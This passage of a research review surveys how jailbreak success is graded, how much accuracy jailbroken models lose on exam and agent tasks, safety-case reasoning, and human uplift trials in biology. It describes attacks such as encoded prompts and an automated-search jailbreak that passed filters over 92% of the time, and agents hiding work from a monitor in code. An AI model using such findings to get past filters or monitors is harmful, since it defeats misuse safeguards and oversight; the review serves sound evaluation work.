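The table gives both studies' results for the 330 answers. The last column shows the attack success rate each grader would have reported, calculated from the other figures. For Mu's tests, recall was also calculated, using the published accuracy and F1 score (a combination of precision and recall), as was precision for JADES and StrongREJECT.

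| Grader | Test | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | | | 22% |
| JailbreakRadar | July, GPT-4o mini as judge | 29.1% | 23.6% | 98.6% | 92% |
| HarmBench classifier | July, own model | 80.3% | 53.5% | 84.9% | 35% |
| StrongREJECT | July, GPT-4o mini as judge | 80.9% | 69.2% | 25.7% | 8% |
| Refusal search plus Llama Guard, a safety filter | July, own model | 77.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
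| JailMeter | July, GPT-4o mini as judge | 97.3% | 93.2% | 94.5% | 22% |
| JailbreakBench | September, Qwen3.8-27B as judge | 85.5% | 64.7% | 75% | 26% |
| StrongREJECT | September, Qwen3.8-27B as judge | 93.0% | 81% | 89% | 24% |
| JADES | September, Qwen3.8-27B as judge | 95.2% | 87% | 92% | 23% |

The Llama Guard method missed every success but was still right 77.9% of the time because most of the answers were failures. JailbreakBench would have reported a success rate of 26%, which is close to the true rate only because its 30 false positives roughly offset the 18 successes it missed. More than a third of the answers it marked as successes were failures.

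StrongREJECT had a recall of 26% in one study and 89% in another, although both used the same rubric and the same set of answers. The most likely reason is a difference in judge model, though the studies may also have used different cut-offs for success. Rankings also differ between studies. JailMeter ranked first in its designers' own comparison, but behind JADES, StrongREJECT and HarmBench when Mu tested it on the answers its designers had collected. Chu and colleagues reported that JADES agreed with people on 98.5% of JailbreakQR, about six percentage points more than Mu found. Mu warns that a grader and a test set from the same team may share assumptions about what success means, and so gives more weight to results that hold on both test sets.

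Even a low false-positive rate can make a failed jailbreak look successful when attackers or researchers repeat a request until the grader reports a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows that if a grader wrongly passes a share *f* of failed answers, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *K* failed attempts is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*K*. If *f* is 2.3% and the model fails to answer the request in all 50 attempts, that chance is about 69%.

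### Graders that miss successes

Grading errors can also lower the measured jailbreak rate. The grader behind the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) was tested against 600 hand-labelled attempts and had a false positive rate of 2.3%, but it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. The labellers were experienced at attacking models but were not experts in biology or the other subjects.

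Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, found much larger losses with small judge models, which researchers like because they are free and run on a single machine. Eight judges classified the same 900 answers as refusals, evasions, compliance or gibberish. Llama-3.1-8B labeled 1.0% as compliance, while gpt-oss-20b labeled 24.8% that way. On a second set of 900, Llama-3.1-8B labeled none as compliance, although its labels matched the reference judge's on 78% of the answers. A developer who relied on it could have declared an unsafe model safe.

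Most of the missing answers were labeled as evasion. Bin Safi suggests that the small models react to style. The instructions describe evasion as drifting into things like fiction or general education, and many jailbroken answers present real content in those forms. As an easy remedy, Bin Safi recommends that papers report the number of answers in each category, the exact judge model and its full instructions, so that readers would notice if no answers had been labeled as compliance.

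The graders in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of hazardous answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Its developers chose that balance because they consider a missed hazard worse than a false alarm. They advise against treating the resulting rates as precise, but think the grading is steady enough to compare systems. That is a reasonable defence of using the benchmark to rank systems, but it doesn't help measure how much dangerous information they revealed.

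### Whether graders check the truth

Most of the figures so far measure how often graders agree with people, while Bin Safi's compare judge models with one another. The people who labelled the 330 answers looked for complete and relevant ones. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) argued that many apparent jailbreaks are hallucinations and proposed a grader that checks facts. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether common graders can tell true answers from false ones.

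Wu and colleagues used 154 answers from models that had deliberately answered wrongly instead of refusing. A grader that checks accuracy should reject all of them. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, StrongREJECT passed 95.5% and JADES 79.2%. A plain judge model passed 57.8%, and giving it web search lowered that only to 57.1%. They did not check each answer afterwards, so a few may have been harmless mixtures of truth and error or largely correct, but that is unlikely to explain a rate of 95.5%.

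Their own grader, SEAV, breaks an answer into steps, searches the web for evidence on each one and checks that the steps are in a workable order. A judge model then scores how far someone could get by following them. SEAV passed 42.2% of the wrong answers, which was the best result but still poor. With a different judge model and search tool, it passed 18.2%.

On 262 clear-cut answers from JailbreakQR, StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels 92.0% of the time and SEAV 91.6%. Yet the two graders' results on false answers differ by more than fifty points. High agreement with human labels is therefore weak evidence that a grader can recognise a correct answer.

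Wu and colleagues also regraded answers that earlier collections had labelled as successful jailbreaks. SEAV rejected 51% of the sample from JailbreakBench, 35% from WildGuardMix and 22% from GPTFuzz, but none of the 77 from JailbreakQR. Nobody has settled whether SEAV or the old label was right in each case. SEAV can also be too lenient, since it sometimes passes instructions as vague as "tighten until secure". Grading 1,000 answers takes about nine hours and costs about $200, which is expensive.

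The designers of these graders can fairly answer the complaint about truth by pointing out that many of them set out to measure whether safeguards held. A model that tries to help with a weapon fails that test even if its instructions are wrong. Wu and colleagues accept this and present SEAV as an addition to such tests. They say that for some requests any answer other than a refusal should count as a failure.

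### Whether the judge knows enough

A judge model without outside help can only compare an answer with what it learned in training. In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a possible "hallucination loop", in which one model makes something up and another, which also lacks the relevant knowledge, labels it dangerous. They wrote questions on drugs, weapons and fraud from technical manuals and underground forums, and asked them of four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

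On true-or-false questions, where guessing gets 50%, the models averaged between 62% and 67%. On open questions they produced only 17% to 28% of the expected key terms. They did better on multiple choice, at 41% to 62%, even though an answer counted only if the model picked it three times in a row with the options shuffled. Yan and colleagues also replaced the facts in harmful answers with false ones while keeping the malicious tone, and found that judges tend to grade by tone. The models are now well out of date, and current ones surely know more. The underground sources may also contain mistakes, so a correct answer could be marked wrong.

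One remedy is to give the judge a reference answer for comparison. Liu and colleagues use one that lists the main points a real answer would cover. Their judge, GPT-5 mini, classifies each response as a refusal or as irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect or successful. With the reference, the average attack success rate over their twenty combinations was 10%, close to the students' 11%. Without it, the same judge's average was 18.5%. They published only these overall rates, not precision or recall, so errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out, as they did for JailbreakBench.

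The reference answers also came from a model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so "incorrect" means that an answer conflicts with an older chat model's answer. Liu and colleagues report that few of the failures were incorrect and many were unhelpful, but if a reference answer was wrong, the judge could easily pass an answer with the same mistake.

Other studies take the reference from people or published sources. In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies, found that the graders lacked question-specific criteria, and wrote guidelines for each question. Chu and colleagues added a fact-checking step to JADES and tested it on 200 answers to 50 questions that Wikipedia answers. Accuracy rose by more than ten points, to 97%. But with the same step, JADES did slightly worse on the deliberately wrong answers that Wu and colleagues collected, passing 81.8% of them instead of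 79.2%. Fact-checking seems to work when a good reference is available, but there seldom is one for the requests that worry people most.

None of these graders compares an answer with the training data of the model that wrote it, so an attack success rate can't show whether the answer was copied, recombined or new. The graders that search the web come closest, but they look for published support, so a high score from SEAV suggests that the information was already public. If a jailbroken model produced a new finding, no web page would confirm it, and SEAV would probably mark the crucial step as unverified and lower the score.

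## Accuracy of jailbroken answers on questions with known answers

Unlike most forbidden requests, exam questions have reliable answers. Researchers can apply a jailbreak to questions from a biology or mathematics test, check the replies against the answer key, and compare the score with the same model's score without the jailbreak. This measures how much of its ability the model keeps when jailbroken, at least on harmless questions.

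### Lower scores on general knowledge

A model may answer a forbidden request poorly because it is withholding information or because it can't do better. In 2024, Souly and colleagues separated these explanations by testing jailbreaks on models that had no reason to refuse. They gave GPT-4o 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, using each of 37 jailbreaks. GPT-4o answers such questions without a jailbreak, so any jailbreak that lowered its score must have reduced its ability to answer rather than its willingness. They also sent the 313 forbidden requests from StrongREJECT, with the same jailbreaks, to Dolphin, an open model whose developers had trained away its refusals.

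In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in ordinary models tended to lower performance the most, whether measured by GPT-4o's exam score or the quality of Dolphin's answers. Attackers seemed to face a tradeoff between overcoming refusals and getting good answers.

The evidence was weak, though. A score on 171 questions can be off by about seven percentage points by chance. Dolphin's scores came from the StrongREJECT rubric, which doesn't check whether answers are true. GPT-4o also did not refuse the exam questions even without a jailbreak, whereas an attacker wants answers to questions the model would otherwise refuse.

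### The jailbreak tax

To measure the accuracy of jailbroken answers properly, researchers need a model that refuses questions with known answers, and a copy of the same model that doesn't refuse them. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got both by making models refuse questions on harmless subjects. They used Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with versions of 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. They sometimes gave it a standing instruction not to answer questions about mathematics or biology. They also retrained the two smaller versions on examples of refusals. The 70-billion version refused 99.6% of school mathematics questions when given the instruction and 95.5% after the retraining.

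One study applied eight jailbreaks and compared the accuracy of the answers with the original model's score. It used 1,000 questions from the WMDP biology test and 1,000 from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. For harder questions, it used MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty.

The formula for the jailbreak tax is:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

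The jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect the jailbreak tax. They lower the attack success rate, which the team reported separately.

The 70-billion-parameter version normally got 93.9% of the school problems right. Under the worst jailbreak the tax was 91%, meaning the model lost 91% of that accuracy and got only about 8.5% of the problems right. If such an attack also drew an answer only half the time, the attacker would get correct answers to about 4% of the questions.

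Attacks that substantially reworded the request reduced accuracy the most, while others reduced it little or not at all. The wrong answers didn't necessarily look wrong. In one problem about a worker's earnings, the correct answer was 20 kilograms, but the jailbroken model set out its working in detail, misapplied some pay rises and arrived at 7. Someone who couldn't do the calculation would have had no reason to doubt it, and people who ask a chat model for dangerous instructions are presumably often unable to check the answers too.

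To check whether teaching the models to refuse had damaged them in a way no jailbreak could undo, the team tried reversing that teaching. They added a contrary instruction to the models that had been instructed to refuse, and retrained the others on ordinary questions and answers. The contrary instruction restored full accuracy in both subjects, and the retraining restored most of it. The models had therefore kept the knowledge, so the loss of accuracy under other attacks must have come from the attacks themselves. The refusing models also did about as well as the originals on unrelated subjects.

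These reversals show that a jailbreak can leave a model's accuracy intact, but not that attackers can use such a jailbreak. An ordinary user of a commercial model can't edit the developer's instructions or retrain the model at will. Another attack leaves the question unchanged, reduces accuracy only slightly and needs no such access, but in one biology test it got an answer less than 20% of the time.

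Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often an attack worked and how much it reduced accuracy. Two attacks with similar success rates could reduce it by very different amounts. Even a perfectly graded success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether the answers are right. The largest Llama was a partial exception on biology, where the most successful attacks also tended to reduce accuracy the most. Harder questions did not increase the loss. On the hardest competition problems, the worst attack removed more than 80% of the model's accuracy, but the loss was no larger than on school arithmetic.

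The team also tested refusals that a developer had built into a model. They had GPT-4o rewrite school problems, turning a question about apples into one about bombs, for example, while keeping the numbers and the answer the same. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, refused 92.8% of these. Because the odd setting might itself confuse the model, the team kept only questions whose harmless version, about unicorns or magic potions, it had answered correctly. Two of the attacks then got answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy was 26%, far less than the 91% loss in the earlier test. This was arguably the team's most realistic test, but it covered only one model and one type of question.

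The jailbreak tax formula can understate the damage on multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns marks. The 70-billion-parameter Llama normally scored 79.2% on the four-option biology questions. If a jailbreak reduced it to pure guessing, it would still score about 25%, so the tax would be only 68% even though nothing useful was left. On the school problems, where the model has to produce a number, the tax can approach 100%. A lower tax in biology is therefore not good evidence that factual knowledge survives a jailbreak better than arithmetic does.

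### Smaller losses in stronger models

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic published a similar study of newer models. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, ranging from Haiku 4.5, the weakest, to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked real safeguards, including testers at the UK and US government AI institutes and outsiders who had sent their methods to Anthropic for a reward. Nineteen of the jailbreaks encoded the text, so the model had to decipher it.

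The models answered five multiple-choice tests on biology and related science. Like MMLU, these tests contain harmless questions that the models would answer without a jailbreak, so the team assumed that the measured effects of jailbreaks carry over to harmful requests. They tried ten ways of asking for each answer, such as telling the model to reason first or to criticise its own reply, and kept the best score on each test for each jailbreak and for the baseline. This is fairer than a single attempt because a serious attacker would also try several approaches.

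The table gives the average loss in accuracy across the 28 jailbreaks, calculated from the published figures. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, VCT covers practical virology, and the last two tests cover laboratory protocols and planning gene-cloning experiments.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | WMDP-Bio | VCT | ProtocolQA | CloningScenarios | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
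| Haiku 4.5 | 39% | 33% | 32% | 30% | 31% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 27% | 14% | 34% | 18% | 30% | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 24% | 10% | 21% | 11% | 27% | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 18% | 7% | 11% | 6% | 17% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17% | 6% | 12% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 6% | 2% | 6% | 0% | 25% | 8% |

The bottom two rows are for the same model, but in the last row it could reason for as long as it was able to before answering, which reduced the average loss from 11% to 8%. Most of the remaining loss came from the cloning test, and without that test the average would have been about 3.5%. Reasoning raised the model's normal score on the cloning questions from 75.8% to 97.0% but its jailbroken score only from 62.7% to 73.2%, so the gain was about half as large under the jailbreaks.

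The stronger models seem to do better largely because they can decipher the codes. In a check of three models' answers on GPQA Diamond, deciphering the question was closely associated with answering it correctly, and Opus 4.5 could decipher several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without a code reduced even Sonnet 4's accuracy relatively little. Accuracy losses also tended to grow with the amount of text a jailbreak added.

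Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that call for more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues measured the need for reasoning by how much the models' scores without a jailbreak rose when they could reason before answering. The rise was about 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 1 on WMDP-Bio. On average across the models, the jailbreaks lowered accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP-Bio. The team calls this pattern suggestive because it rests on only five tests. The length of the jailbreaks may explain some of the pattern, since a typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to a cloning question, many times more than on any other test.

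These averages include many jailbreaks that an attacker couldn't use, because most of the 28 don't get past Anthropic's current filters. But the strongest one, which came from an automated search, got past them 92% to 100% of the time on 25 harmful biology requests, across the three models they protected. Those models lost less than 5% of their accuracy, and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 2%. The next strongest jailbreak got through 84% of the time on two of the models and reduced accuracy by 10% to 14%, while some of the elaborate codes that often got through reduced it by about a third.

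Zhu and colleagues compared 135 versions of the strongest attack and found that the versions that fooled the filters better did not tend to damage the model more. They suggest that the attack affects the filter but doesn't change the question, so the model can ignore the extra text.

A percentage loss can also make a jailbroken model look weaker than it is. With maximum thinking, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker who wants the best available answer would prefer the stronger model, even if the jailbreak slightly reduces its accuracy.

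### Tasks with many steps

People increasingly use models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps with tools such as email and web search. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 harmful tasks for agents, in areas such as fraud and harassment, each paired with a harmless one. For instance, buying a forged passport was paired with reporting a lost passport to the consulate. The tools were simulated, and ordinary code did most of the marking, for example by checking whether an email went to the right address.

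Jailbroken agents did nearly as well on the harmful tasks they didn't refuse as on harmless versions of the same tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks and 82% on the harmless ones, while GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9%. The jailbreak tax was therefore about 0.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6% for GPT-4o. Some of GPT-4o's shortfall may have come from incomplete compliance rather than lost skill, since it sometimes wrote a post discouraging self-harm when asked for one encouraging it.

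Unlike the exam studies, this experiment used requests that were actually harmful. But Andriushchenko and colleagues used only one jailbreak template for these results, and they describe the tasks, which each needed two to eight tools, as relatively easy. The harmless version of each task also differs slightly from the harmful one, so small differences between the scores don't mean much.

Zhu and colleagues found much larger losses on harder work. They gave open-ended biology research tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals, which normally scored 58.6%. Under nine jailbreaks, each tested on 30 tasks, its score fell by an average of 40%, to about 35%. One jailbreak lowered the score by only 1.7%, and the worst lowered it by 75.6%.

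Part of the reason is that the team assumed a monitor would read everything the agent wrote. An attacker using a code would therefore need the agent to stay in code for the whole task, while the agents in *AgentHarm* could work in plain English. The code can't be the whole explanation, because jailbreaks without one also lowered performance by more than 10%. Small errors plausibly build up over a long task, but the team didn't test this.

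The agents also often failed to keep up the disguise. Depending on the code, they stuck to it in 27.5% to 76.5% of their turns, so a real monitor would probably have caught them. But a patient attacker might adapt the jailbreaks better than the researchers did. The attack that had barely lowered exam scores was among those that substantially lowered performance here, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to how they adapted it rather than to lost ability. They call the experiment preliminary, and the 40% figure suggests only that exam results may not carry over to long projects.

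### Why the two studies disagree about stronger models

In 2025 tests, increasing model size from 8 billion to 405 billion weights did not reduce the jailbreak tax (the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken) for most attacks. In 2026 tests, going from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking cut the tax by about three quarters. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the tests compared different models.

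The two studies tested models with almost no overlap in ability. On WMDP biology questions, the largest Llama normally scored 82.8% and Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the Claude models, scored 82.2%. The studies prompted their models differently, so the comparison is rough, but the earlier study's range of ability seems to end about where the later one's begins. Haiku 4.5 still lost a third of its accuracy when jailbroken. The loss may begin to shrink only once models are good enough to handle the extra work a jailbreak gives them. The newer models can also reason at length before answering, which may also help.

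The two studies also used different attacks, which probably matters as much. The attack with the 91% tax used another AI model to reword the request. Zhu and colleagues tested only jailbreaks that follow a fixed template and need no AI model to write them, so they left out the type that had reduced accuracy the most in 2025. A question written in code keeps all its information, so a model that can read the code loses little accuracy. Rewording can distort the question, for example by dropping a number that even a more capable model couldn't recover. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewording model to leave the original question unchanged, but it may not always have done so. These two studies don't show how much the same attack would reduce Opus 4.6's accuracy.

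A smaller difference between the studies is how they treat refusals. The 2025 study's "jailbreak tax" leaves out questions that the model refused, while the 2026 figures count every question without a correct answer as a failure. If any models refused, the true loss of ability is slightly smaller than the 2026 study reports, which would strengthen its conclusion.

All of the 2026 results come from one company's models. The team expects the trend to hold for other companies' models, and it probably will, since the ability to read a code or ignore irrelevant text isn't unique to Claude. Opus 4.6 is no longer Anthropic's strongest model. If the trend has continued, the latest models lose even less accuracy on exam questions when jailbroken, though the cloning test gives reason to doubt that the loss is zero on every task.

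Both studies measured how much ability a model keeps when jailbroken, not whether it can produce new knowledge. Every question had an answer that somebody had already written down, and a model could get it right by remembering it or by combining facts from several sources. Even if a jailbroken model had lost no accuracy, that would have shown only that it could still answer such questions. Unrestricted models have since proved new theorems and found unknown software flaws, but neither team tested a jailbroken model on work like this. Such work takes long chains of reasoning, which jailbreaks seem to damage most, so a 2% loss on an exam is a poor guide to how well a jailbroken model would do it.

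### Whether a safety argument can count on the loss

Before releasing a powerful model, some developers write a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. If jailbreaks reliably made models less capable, a developer could count that as an extra layer of protection. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) cited the reduced ability of jailbroken models as part of its evidence that its safeguards against weapons misuse were good enough.

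In a public challenge, people tried to get a model behind an earlier version of the filters to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Graders gave points for details that often appeared in the unrestricted model's answers. Averaged over the eight questions, the jailbroken answers that passed scored 4.8 and the unrestricted model's scored 7.0, so the jailbroken answers contained roughly 30% less of this detail.

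That comparison is weaker than it looks because, as Anthropic acknowledged, participants moved on to the next question once they passed instead of trying to improve their answers. On six of the eight questions, the average jailbroken score was within 0.2 points of the pass mark. The scores may therefore depend more on where Anthropic set the pass mark than on what the jailbreaks did to the model. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored higher than the unrestricted ones.

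A year later, Zhu and colleagues advised that safety cases for the most capable models should not rely on jailbreaks reducing the model's ability. They say a developer shouldn't lower its estimate of the help a jailbroken model could give without testing the particular combination of model, jailbreak and task. Their advice is more credible because they work for the company whose earlier argument it undermines.

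Their advice holds even if one doubts the exact percentages. A safety case needs assurance about the attacks people will really use, and an average over many jailbreaks doesn't provide it, because attackers can choose the ones that work best. Souly and colleagues had already found in 2024 that most of their 37 jailbreaks scored badly, but picking the best one for each request gave average scores between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1 on three models. Those are rubric scores rather than accuracy, but they show that a low average can be a poor guide to the worst case.

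*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates the publication of a working jailbreak and cautiously assumes that the model would then behave as it did before the developer added safeguards. Anthropic's draft severity scale instead accounts for output quality separately for each jailbreak. This is sensible for known jailbreaks, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also has to allow for undiscovered ones. Because those can't be tested, it is safer to assume that they won't make the model less capable.

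## Trials of people with AI against people with only the internet

A jailbroken model may answer correctly and still be useless to someone who could have found the same answer with a search engine. Exam scores can't rule this out because they don't measure what a person could have managed without the model. Researchers test this directly by giving two groups of people the same task and letting both search the web, but letting only one use AI models. If a search engine would do as well, the internet-only group should score about as high as the other.

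By the start of 2024, testers had got GPT-4 and Anthropic's models to share information about biological weapons. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) points out that this didn't show whether the models made the information easier to get, since the internet has plenty of it too. Researchers usually decide at random who gets a model and who gets only the internet. If volunteers chose for themselves, the keenest and most skilled computer users might all choose the models, and their results would make the models look better than they are.

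A trial measures how much help people got but doesn't show whether the model found existing information, recombined it or produced a new finding.

### Uplift as a ratio and as a difference

Researchers can express uplift, the improvement a model makes over the resources people would otherwise have, in two ways:

uplift as a ratio = success rate with a model / success rate with only the internet

uplift as a difference = success rate with a model − success rate with only the internet

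Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 succeeds at a very hard task with only the internet, and 4 in 1,000 succeed with a model. The ratio of the success rates is 4, but the difference is only 0.3 percentage points, and 996 in 1,000 still fail with the model. On an easier task, the success rate might rise from 20% to 80%. The ratio is again 4, but the difference is 60 points. A small ratio can also go with a large difference. If the success rate rises from 60% to 90%, the ratio is only 1.5, but 300 more people in every 1,000 succeed.

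The difference in success rates is usually the better guide to practical effects, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. Three extra successes for every thousand who try could matter a great deal if each could kill many people. This point is part of the later dispute over how to judge harm.

Some studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. If 20% of one group and 80% of the other succeed, their odds are 0.25 and 4, which gives an odds ratio of 16 even though the second group's success rate is only four times the first's. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare, but the two differ more as success becomes common.

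### Two early trials

In 2023, the American research organisation RAND ran one of the first trials. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how 12 teams of three researchers each planned an imaginary biological attack over seven weeks, with up to 80 hours per researcher. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two chat models. Experts rated the biology and the practical organisation of each plan from 1 to 9. RAND multiplied the two ratings and took the square root, so that a very low rating on either would pull down the plan's score.

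Plans from the teams with models scored 3.30 on average, and those from the internet-only teams 3.52. If the models had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least that large 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough for an effective attack. But with only four internet-only teams, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Mouton and colleagues think that differences between the teams' members probably mattered much more than access to a model. The problematic answers that the models gave mostly matched what was already online, and one team said its model "doesn't seem to have anything that's not in the literature".

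In a later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey are much more pessimistic. They conclude from a set of examples that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Examples can show what a model can explain, but not how far the same user would have got with a search engine.

OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants had up to five hours for five written tasks, which experts scored out of 10 without knowing who had used a model. Those with GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy, by an average of 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, though OpenAI notes that a test of total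 accuracy alone would have been significant.

The graders also scored innovation, meaning approaches that the marking scheme didn't anticipate. This was the closest any of these trials came to testing for new findings. Scores were low in both groups, and GPT-4 did not raise them. OpenAI cautions that the participants may have preferred well-known methods they trusted. Models have also changed so much since GPT-4 that this result is very weak evidence about current ones.

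### Written and coding tasks

By 2025 the models were much better. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. ("In silico" means done on a computer.) Those with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. The tasks came from eight sets covering subjects such as virology, molecular biology and programming for laboratory work.

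The study consisted of two experiments. Ten people, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered the multiple-choice and short written questions. They alternated between working with and without models, so each person's results with models could be compared with their own results without them. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds, did the coding and design tasks, each working either only with models or only without them. The time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a typical question to 13 hours for the longest task.

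The main result is that novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly as those without. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2.63 to 6.87. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, a difference of about 12 percentage points, so novices with models were about 3.5 times as accurate, not 4.16 times. That is a large gain, but they still got most of the questions wrong.

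The low scores partly reflect strict marking. On three of the tests, participants had to select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. On one of these, a test of practical virology, the average score rose from 5.1% without models to 27.7% with them. On a test about working with human pathogens, it rose from 10.4% to 41.3%. The largest gain was on a coding task, from 16.7% to 77.8%. On another coding task, both groups scored zero.

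Zhang and colleagues had scores from human experts for four of the tests, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of them, including the virology test, where the experts scored 22.2%, and the pathogen test, where they scored 31.0%. The experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%. The comparison favours the novices because they had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had only 15 to 30. The experts also couldn't use AI, so the result doesn't show that a novice with a model would match an expert with one.

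The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. In molecular biology, models working alone scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as the people using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology research, the models scored 60.5% and the assisted novices 42.2%. Many participants would apparently have scored higher by copying a good model's answers. Instead, most tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed doubts when comparing answers from different models. Novices may not know enough to do this well. Participants who were completely certain of an answer were right only about 45% of the time with models, and about 35% without them.

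On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test that covers many subjects, novices with AI scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that back-and-forth conversation helps more with open-ended questions. A simpler possible explanation is that a few participants found the test's questions posted online in full, which led the team to stop collecting data on it early.

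The only test on which models gave no advantage is more relevant to whether they reveal anything new. On a long virology design task, the internet-only group scored 58.2% and the group with models 53.4%, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers had given everyone the main published paper on the subject, and they suspect that this removed much of the models' usual advantage. If so, part of the gain on other tasks probably came from models finding and explaining published work. The evidence is thin, because it comes from a single task and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions in the participants' version.

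### Work in a real laboratory

Someone who can answer questions about an experiment may not be able to do it. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

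The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Before the assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using chat models. The five tasks were pipetting (measuring out tiny amounts of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Together they represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the materials were harmless and the tasks did not form a usable process.

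Participants got goals but no instructions. They had to work out a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They couldn't ask another person for help, but they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. Four people with models and five without completed all three. The table shows the results for this outcome and for each task. The completion rates for all tasks except cell culture are calculated from the published differences and ratios.

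| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
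| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Every interval for the difference includes zero, so none of these results is clear evidence that models helped or hurt. The table also shows why uplift is worth reporting as both a ratio and a difference. RNA measurement has the highest ratio but only about four more successes per hundred people, while cell culture has a much lower ratio but nearly fourteen more.

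The secondary results are somewhat more favourable to the models. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, against 62.5% of those without. The difference was statistically significant, though the team did not correct for having tested several tasks. People with models also finished cell culture about six days sooner on average. When the team divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

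Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all five tasks to estimate the effect on a typical task of this kind. Their best estimate is that models multiply the success rate by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so a modest benefit and no benefit are both plausible. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

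In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with models would complete the three core tasks, a difference of 15 percentage points and a ratio of 2.25. That difference is far above the trial's interval, which ends at 6.9 points, but the ratio is within its interval, which extends to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not enable many novices to complete this work in eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence that the models did not double a small chance of success.

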